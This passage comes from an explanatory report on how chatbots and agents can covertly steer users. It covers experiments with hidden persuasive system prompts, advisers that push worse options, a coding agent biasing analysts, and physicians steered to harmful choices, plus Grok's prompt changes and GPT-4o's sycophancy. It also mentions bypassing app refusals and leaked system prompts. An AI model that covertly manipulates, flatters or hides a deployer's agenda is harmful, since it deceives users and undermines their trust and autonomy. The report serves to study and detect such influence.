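### From moral dilemmas to policy views

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other from whatever outcome is best overall. They worked through OpenAI's programming interface, so their study is also not evidence about activation steering.

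In the first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before answering again, and two weeks after that they answered alone once more. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so the two moral outlooks conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it on either view. The standard method for separating the outlooks assumes that a person first follows outcomes with probability *U* and, failing that, follows the rule against harm with probability *D*. This gives

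share of harm rejected when the outlooks agree = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

share of harm rejected when they conflict = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*. Someone who rejects harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the outlooks agree, and in six of the ten where they conflict, has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6/0.7, or 0.86.

Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-following and 0.98 in outcome-following, with each group leaning toward the outlook its chatbot promoted. A difference of 0.98 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scored above about 84% of the other group. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These figures compare groups whose chatbots pushed in opposite directions. In a second study with 274 Americans, one chatbot raised the outlook it promoted by 0.77 standard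 deviations and the other by 0.67, relative to people who had answered alone.

Those effects are roughly twenty times the covert effect on economic policy. But participants in the first study averaged 49 exchanges with their chatbot, all about the dilemmas that Lyu and colleagues then used to measure the change. Some may simply have remembered a good argument about a particular dilemma. The researchers did not tell participants which moral framework their chatbot followed, though an attentive person might have guessed after 20 dilemmas.

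The second study also asked about 11 new policies that neither chatbot had been set up to discuss. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The list included both abortion freedom and firearm restrictions, so people seem to have become warier of change rather than more left-wing or right-wing. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

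These indirect effects are statistical estimates of how much the chatbot influenced people through their moral outlook. They are weaker evidence than a difference in policy support between randomly assigned groups. If they are correct, a deployer could affect users' political opinions without its chatbot mentioning politics, and users would have no political statement to object to.

Together, the moral experiments suggest that limited exposure to the chatbot's arguments, rather than secrecy, explains the small effect in the field. When the experiment guaranteed that people would discuss the question, they changed their answers without being told the chatbot's aim. They may also hold weaker views about invented dilemmas than about economic policy, which would make their moral answers easier to change.

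### Slanted framing

Velez and colleagues tested direct counter-argument on one policy. A deployer might prefer a slant in every relevant answer, such as mentioning a policy's costs before its benefits or choosing examples that favour one side. A slant would suit activation steering better than counter-argument does, because the same push applies to every user. People would also encounter the slant whenever they asked for facts, even if they had offered no opinion.

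The limited evidence suggests that mild slants do little. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with models that gave information in their usual way, including any political lean they already had. The pooled persuasive effect was 3.5 percentage points, and telling models to argue for a side increased it sharply. The models' natural lean had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

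A company could make the lean stronger than it naturally is. A hidden lean can also work well on decisions people make with an assistant's help. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, experts followed an AI agent's undisclosed lean on 86% of analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. The two results don't conflict, because accepting a suggestion in the middle of a task is easier than giving up a political opinion.

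### One point across a population

A shift of one percentage point means that about one person in a hundred ends up on the other side. The effect is negligible for any single user, but how much it matters for a company with millions of users depends on how the company uses it.

Suppose 30 million people vote in a referendum, 12 million of them regularly use one company's chatbot, and half of those users disagree with the company's position. If covert argument converts 1% of the 6 million who disagree, 60,000 people switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin shifts by 120,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total, which would change the result only if the vote were very close.

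The calculation assumes that the effect is real, that it would be as large on an issue people were hearing about everywhere, and that no rival chatbot pushed the other way. It also assumes that the chatbot argues in only one direction, as one deployed with a political aim would. The experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so across a whole country many of its conversions would cancel out.

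One point is not small for political persuasion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Campaigns still pay for advertisements, and a deployer would spend almost nothing to add a covert argument to conversations it already hosts. But it would be risking its reputation for a gain it could detect only by running a large randomised experiment on its own users.

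### Training a model to persuade

A company might persuade users more in each conversation by making the model better at arguing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to move them towards one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The model argued a case on an assigned subject, so most people could probably tell which way it was trying to persuade them, even if they didn't know its instructions.

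When simply told to be persuasive, the models moved people's views by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, an increase of 27%. These are points on a scale of agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The team tried two kinds of training for persuasion. Fine-tuning models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted shift.

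This method raised the effect of the open models by 2.3 points on average. The small Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their 12 candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The method doesn't change the chatbot's weights or activations, so a company renting a closed model could use it, and the user would see only the selected reply.

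Ordinary training may matter more than the reward model. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart when the team compared them directly, which is more than the reward model's average gain in any group of models. Information about the user added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This weakens the common fear that chatbots will persuade mainly by knowing their users intimately.

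Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A deployer that trained a model only to persuade could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to, as could one that steered a model too strongly.

Persuasive models also made more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also found that the models' advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed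 and length.

This suggests another reason covert argument had so little effect over eight weeks. A chatbot that argues its case within an answer about something else has room for only a fact or two, and if it adds twenty more, the user will wonder why. Training for persuasion might make those few facts more persuasive, but no one appears to have tested a model trained this way while it argued covertly in everyday use.

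### Getting people to act without changing their minds

These results all concern opinions, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied what people did, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. The researchers instructed models to get people to sign a real petition, in conversations of about seven minutes, without revealing the attempt to persuade. They told participants the truth at the end. Compared with people who had discussed a neutral subject, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website.

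The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These are too few versions and strategies to rule out a relationship, since a true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with either result.

The strategies provide better evidence. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combined strategy that also let the model stir emotions or ask for a commitment. How much people said they had learned was closely correlated with the change in their opinions, but not with the change in signing.

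Opinions also moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued only against what people already believed, so the small change in attitudes is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could covertly prompt supporters to vote, donate or sign. A company that wanted to help one side might find that easier than changing minds, because it would only have to encourage people who already agreed.

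Signing a petition right after a paid conversation takes little effort, and the models could ask for it directly. In ordinary use, a chatbot would again have to wait for the right topic to come up or risk being noticed by raising it. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to prompting political action with AI is getting people into the conversation, rather than finding the right technique once they are there.

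## Advisers with a hidden preference

People often ask chatbots for practical advice, such as which fitness tracker to buy, how to answer a critical boss, or which statistical method suits their data. A company may profit more directly from influencing these choices than from influencing its users' politics, since it can sell the product its chatbot recommends. Two experiments published in September and October 2026 tested what happens when an adviser has a hidden preference. In both, the researchers hid the preference in written instructions to the model, so neither is evidence about activation steering.

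### A hundred points for the worse option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) first described their experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it on 14 September 2026. They asked 233 people to make three everyday decisions each, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. For purchases, the worse options were a product that did not exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs, and one that required a subscription. For emotional problems, the worse options were to avoid the problem, to vent about it, and to blame oneself.

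People rated the options, discussed them with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to serve the user. The second had the hidden aim of promoting a particular worse option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS version, reports that the instructions expressed the aim as a score. The adviser earned 100 points if the user ended up with the promoted option, 50 for either of the other worse ones and nothing for the best.

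| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Odds of preferring the promoted option to the best one, relative to neutral | 1 | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Odds of preferring the promoted option to the best one, relative to neutral | 1 | 5.52 | 5.71 |
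| Called the adviser helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

An odds ratio of 5.24 means that the odds of preferring the worse option were 5.24 times as high, not that people were 5.24 times as likely to prefer it. Suppose 20% of people would prefer it after neutral advice. The odds are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 5.24 gives odds of 1.31, which is a probability of 1.31/2.31, or about 57%. The hidden aim would have raised the share by 37 percentage points and made the preference a little under three times as common. If only 5% had preferred the worse option after neutral advice, the same odds ratio would raise the share to about 22%, a gain of 17 points.

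The 20% and 5% are illustrations, but they show how similar odds ratios can correspond to different shifts. The advisers with a hidden aim shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 for emotional problems. The comparison with the neutral adviser is essential because some people moved to a worse option even after neutral advice. In the 2025 version, this happened with the neutral adviser in 28% of purchase decisions according to the results, or 36% according to the abstract, compared with about 60% for the advisers with a hidden aim.

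Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tactics made the adviser more effective overall. For purchases, the tactics more than doubled the share of people who mentioned an ulterior motive, so a deployer who wanted to escape notice would do better without them. The researchers had not asked about ulterior motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

### A coin flip for fifty analysts

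The people in that experiment were choosing for themselves and had no special knowledge. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises a trial with professionals, which Herdagdelen and colleagues describe in full. Fifty analysts who specialise in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate how much an advice service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand the service or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

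The analysts therefore had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measure yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms directly with statistical adjustments, or compare how they changed over time;
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms only, or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to those that produce more.

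Both options were defensible each time. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A hidden system prompt told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, explains. Because the coin knew nothing about the analysts' own preferences, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched its lean about half the time. They matched it 86% of the time. The trial's main measure puts this another way:

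effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time in both directions, the difference is 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points, which is the effect Herdagdelen and colleagues report.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect (17 points), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By then, however, the earlier choices had strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A deployer could therefore influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing the technical choices that lead to it.

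### What the analysts noticed

Nobody suspected that the agent had an assigned preference. Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts were.

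Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor a low opinion of AI reliably protected them, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. The trial had only 50 people, though, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which professionals also misjudged their own independence. False asking prices swayed estate agents' property valuations as much as students', but the agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

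The analysts' agent made a good case for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. It did not have to deceive anyone. Its conduct is hard to classify under Google DeepMind's (2026) distinction between rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation, which exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The agent used facts, and neither option was harmful, but a coin flip rather than the client's interest determined its side. It was still covert influence, because the analysts did not know the agent had been instructed to promote one option.

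### Satisfied users and honest advice

People can be satisfied with a chatbot that has a hidden aim, so the user ratings a company might cite are weak evidence that its chatbot gives good advice. For emotional problems, Sabour and colleagues found that 86.5% of people called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. A survey would need roughly 36,000 people for each adviser to have a good chance of detecting a real difference that small. It would also need an honest version for comparison, which outsiders rarely have. For purchases, the gap was nearly 11 points, but anyone who saw only the 86.8% rating for the adviser with a hidden aim would probably think it was a good product.

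Users can also be right that a biased adviser has helped them. In the Anthropic trial, 6% of the analyses people did with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. The comparison is weak, because only 11 people worked without the agent and they had chosen to do so. But if an agent saves somebody half an hour and catches their coding errors, they have good reason to rate it highly, and that rating doesn't show whether the agent also biased the result.

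Aiming to satisfy users can by itself distort an AI's advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. Such an AI has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can discount the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt treat the AI's agreement as more informative than it is.

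### Why choices move further than political opinions

The analysts often had no opinion for the agent to overcome. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before they had taken one, and in 39% they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Most people have heard about taxes for years before a chatbot mentions them, but few have a settled view on how to weight farms in an invented cooperative. People tend to be drawn toward whatever is suggested first, which psychologists call anchoring, and the effect is probably strongest when they have no prior view.

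Weak opinions can't be the whole explanation, however. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Having asked for help may have made them more likely to switch. Someone who consults an adviser expects to use the advice, and rejecting it means doing more of the work alone. In the eight-week field experiment, by contrast, the covert arguments arrived while people were using a chatbot for something else.

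The timing also helps the adviser. Sabour and colleagues recorded people's preferences straight after the conversation, before they could read a review or ask a friend. A political opinion has to last through weeks of news and argument before an election, but a company makes its sale as soon as the user pays, even if the effect of the advice wears off the next day.

Some of the contrast comes from what the studies compared. Everyone in Sabour's experiment had a long conversation about the decision, so the fairer political comparison is the single open conversation in the field experiment, which moved answers by 21 points, rather than the covert arguments, which moved them by one. The shift of up to 20 points for emotional problems is about the same size, and the shift of up to 38 points for purchases is less than twice as large. The 86% also doesn't measure persuasion, because people can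 follow a suggestion about a statistical method without coming to believe anything new. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

### Invented scenarios and low stakes

Participants in Sabour's experiment spent no money and faced no consequences from bad advice, and the researchers describe the scenarios as "hypothetical, low-stakes". The analysts had no real client and were new to farming. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls their task relatively low-stakes and fairly neutral in values, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. If she is right, a hidden preference would influence somebody choosing a mortgage less than it influenced the participants in either experiment.

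An experiment with doctors suggests that relevant expertise and a serious subject are not enough to protect users from steering. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the field they all worked in. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, the first steering them towards correct options and the second towards harmful ones. Harmful decisions rose from 2% under the first set to 49% under the second, and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the second version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

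Those physicians knew that no patient would be harmed, so they might behave differently on a ward. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* put real money at stake and found that donations to charity did not vary with the advice, even though participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. But the experiment apparently did not give its advisers a side to promote, so some may have encouraged donations and others discouraged them, leaving the average unchanged. People also tend to have firmer views about giving to charity than about fitness trackers.

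The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but a weaker reason to expect no effect, particularly on the many small purchases and technical decisions that really are low-stakes. A company could benefit from steering a million such decisions even if each one was unimportant.

### Preferences nobody wrote down

An agent can have a consistent preference without any hidden instruction. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran their agent on the farming problem with no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same agent, their reports could agree because of its preference, and readers might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

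Some preferences that nobody assigned to a model work against the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 personal agents on flights, health insurance and graduate programmes, in 325,000 trials without human participants. Without being told to, eight of them systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made identical requests. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, and agents could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the purchase. A company that noticed this pattern and quietly kept it for the revenue would be influencing its users covertly.

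Letting an AI agent make the whole decision may reduce the harm from a biased source, but does not remove it. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers fed a model false sources and told it to reframe the evidence. This lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding for them by up to 28.

A deployer would struggle to use activation steering to promote one named product or statistical method, but could more easily tilt a model towards more expensive or more cautious options in general. No one has tested whether people would follow a steered preference as readily as an instructed one, but they would see only the advice, and people in the experiments could rarely tell from the advice alone where it came from.

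## Grok and GPT-4o in 2025: changes that users noticed

In spring 2025, users of two commercial chatbots noticed changes within days, whereas few people in the experiments on hidden preferences suspected anything. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up South African politics in replies about baseball. GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, began flattering people extravagantly. Grok's change was in its system prompt, and GPT-4o's came from training. Neither company mentioned activation steering in its explanation.

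### "White genocide" in replies about baseball

People on the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly, as PolitiFact explains. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. Grok gave them and then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Other users got similar digressions about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are targets of organised extermination.

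xAI gave its explanation on Thursday night. In the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Someone had therefore meant to alter Grok's political answers, although xAI says that person broke its rules. The company didn't say what had happened to those responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

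Users had noticed Grok's behaviour by Wednesday afternoon, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. CNBC reproduced it from several accounts, and it had stopped by Thursday morning. Fortune (2025) wrote that users had seen the pattern "over the last few days", which doesn't match the timing xAI gave. Outsiders couldn't resolve the discrepancy because they had no dated record of the prompt.

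Users couldn't rely on Grok's own explanations in place of such a record. Grok first answered that it appeared to have instructions to address the topic, which was roughly right. Madison365 reports that it later told CNN it had raised an incorrect topic and then failed to move on. Users couldn't tell which explanation to believe until xAI confirmed the first.

It was the second such incident in three months. In February, X users had found that a change to the system prompt briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change and said that reviewers had missed it.

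After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing files and tracking changes to them. xAI said the public would be able to review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*.

### What the published prompts left out

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI added an instruction in early July to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and that users accused Grok of tilting to the right. Willison quotes the next sentence in the prompt, "No need to repeat this to the user." Users could have learned of the instruction by reading the prompt, but probably not by only chatting with Grok.

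On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison at first suspected lines in the published prompt, including one that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then experimented with the prompt and blamed other lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Willison found that the "not afraid to offend" line had never appeared in the published prompts. He noted that xAI was updating the public copy by hand and urged it to automate the process.

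That same week, users discovered that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. They noticed because the interface displayed the searches. Grok readily repeated its prompt, which made a hidden instruction less likely, and Willison didn't think the prompt was responsible. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. This behavior probably came from training. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

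The prompts also helped outsiders trace less obvious changes. The New York Times ran xAI's past prompts through Grok's programming interface and compared the answers to 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version did not choose either side. The July version, which was instructed to be politically incorrect, named the left. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

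The Times could not have seen this pattern in any single reply. But the accuracy of its reconstruction depended on the record of past prompts, and xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts had shown that the published record was incomplete.

Some of these changes were public. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates (WUSF, 2025). By March 2026, Musk and xAI were advertising Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot, according to *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026).

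However, a company's announced aim is a poor guide to what its model does. When The Washington Post tested several chatbots in June 2026 for Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), Grok still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones, as The Decoder notes.

In October 2026, the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races, and insisted on one name for each. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that when the models named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat about 97% of the time. The researchers got these answers through the programming interface. The consumer apps refused the same question, though Parikh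 could get around the refusals with simple prompts.

Without web search, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of 30 races. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is mostly in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. A published system prompt might not reveal either of these. The researchers also found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, possibly hidden instructions, that they could neither see nor remove.

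### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and expected users to find it fairly subtle, but they complained almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

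By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that GPT-4o was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the reasons. The update flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI saw as a risk to mental health.

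The cause was in post-training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The mechanism is easy to see with two signals:

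reward = main weight × main score + feedback weight × feedback score

Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.7.

| Main weight | Feedback weight | Reward for plain answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

With these invented numbers, the plain answer stays ahead if a fifth of the weight moves to user feedback, but falls behind if slightly more does. Changes that each look harmless can have the same effect together, and OpenAI says each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

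### The tests that missed it

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Engineers called the winning candidate HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The A/B test could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it relied partly on the thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it.

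OpenAI acknowledges that expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and that it launched the model anyway because of positive signals from users. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

The difference matters for whether the flattery was intentional. OpenAI didn't set out to make the model flatter users, and it withdrew the model within days. But if the employees are right, OpenAI released HH after its own specialists had identified the flattery, based on figures showing that people liked the model and returned to it. That would make the flattery close to a deliberate choice.

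OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with personality, deception or made-up facts block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned a trial stage for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

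The commercial pressure continued after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that listed goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The milder version stayed

The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and which employees called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the incident that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GG became the default again, and hundreds of millions of people a day used it without a comparable outcry.

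Signs of a problem had appeared earlier, in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were not complaining. Users are most likely to catch a change when it annoys them, and many people enjoy flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they can't show how many would have happened with a less agreeable model.

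Both companies' best-known failures were blatant. Grok interrupted answers about baseball, and HH praised ideas that users had invented as jokes. These cases show that users can catch a crude change quickly, but they are weak evidence of how often companies make small ones, because nobody reports a change they don't notice. Grok's replies were also public, so strangers could compare them, but most chatbot conversations are private.

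Detecting a small shift takes far more answers than one user is likely to see. If a model's share of slanted answers rose from 20% to 23.4%, an investigator would need about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can collect that many. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for months. But researchers have to be measuring the relevant behavior before the change happens.

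### What a published prompt can reveal

If xAI had already been publishing an accurate, up-to-date system prompt in May 2025, anyone could have read the line about South Africa and seen when it appeared, without testing Grok. The instruction was text that the model received along with the user's question.

A steering vector does not appear in the system prompt. A company could publish the complete and accurate prompt in which it tells its chatbot to treat both parties fairly, while also adding a partisan vector to the activations. A trait trained into the weights, such as GPT-4o's flattery, does not appear in the prompt either. OpenAI used the system prompt to reduce the flattery on the Sunday night, but nobody could have found the cause by reading the earlier prompt.

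### Leaks, staff and rivals

Outsiders also expose changes by extracting system prompts and sharing them. One public collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, covers models from several companies and accepts contributions from anyone. Such leaks make a slanted prompt risky even for a company that does not publish its prompts, but leaked prompts have the same limitation as published ones.

Employees can reveal much more. OpenAI disclosed that users in the A/B test had liked the update, but employees told the Times about the Slack channel and users coming back more often. Engineers also have to build any steering vector or training reward, and any of them might object. But the Times published its account in November 2025, seven months after the update. A small team could also keep a vector secret more easily than a company could hide a dispute over its main product.

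Competitors also have a motive to look for this kind of steering. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI made one part of its release process, and companies can test each other's public chatbots. Musk and other Grok users already post its answers beside those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to argue that the rivals are biased. These comparisons are poor measurements because they are chosen to promote Grok, but a company that tilted its chatbot should still expect hostile experts to examine it. Those experts would be more likely to find a political slant than extra warmth, which rivals might prefer to copy.

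## Audits with access to the model's internals

An auditor who has the weights, or can read the activations of the running system, can look for steering vectors and trained traits that don't appear in a published prompt. What the auditor finds depends heavily on how the company changed the model and on whether the auditor has an unaltered model for comparison.

### Training a model to notice steering

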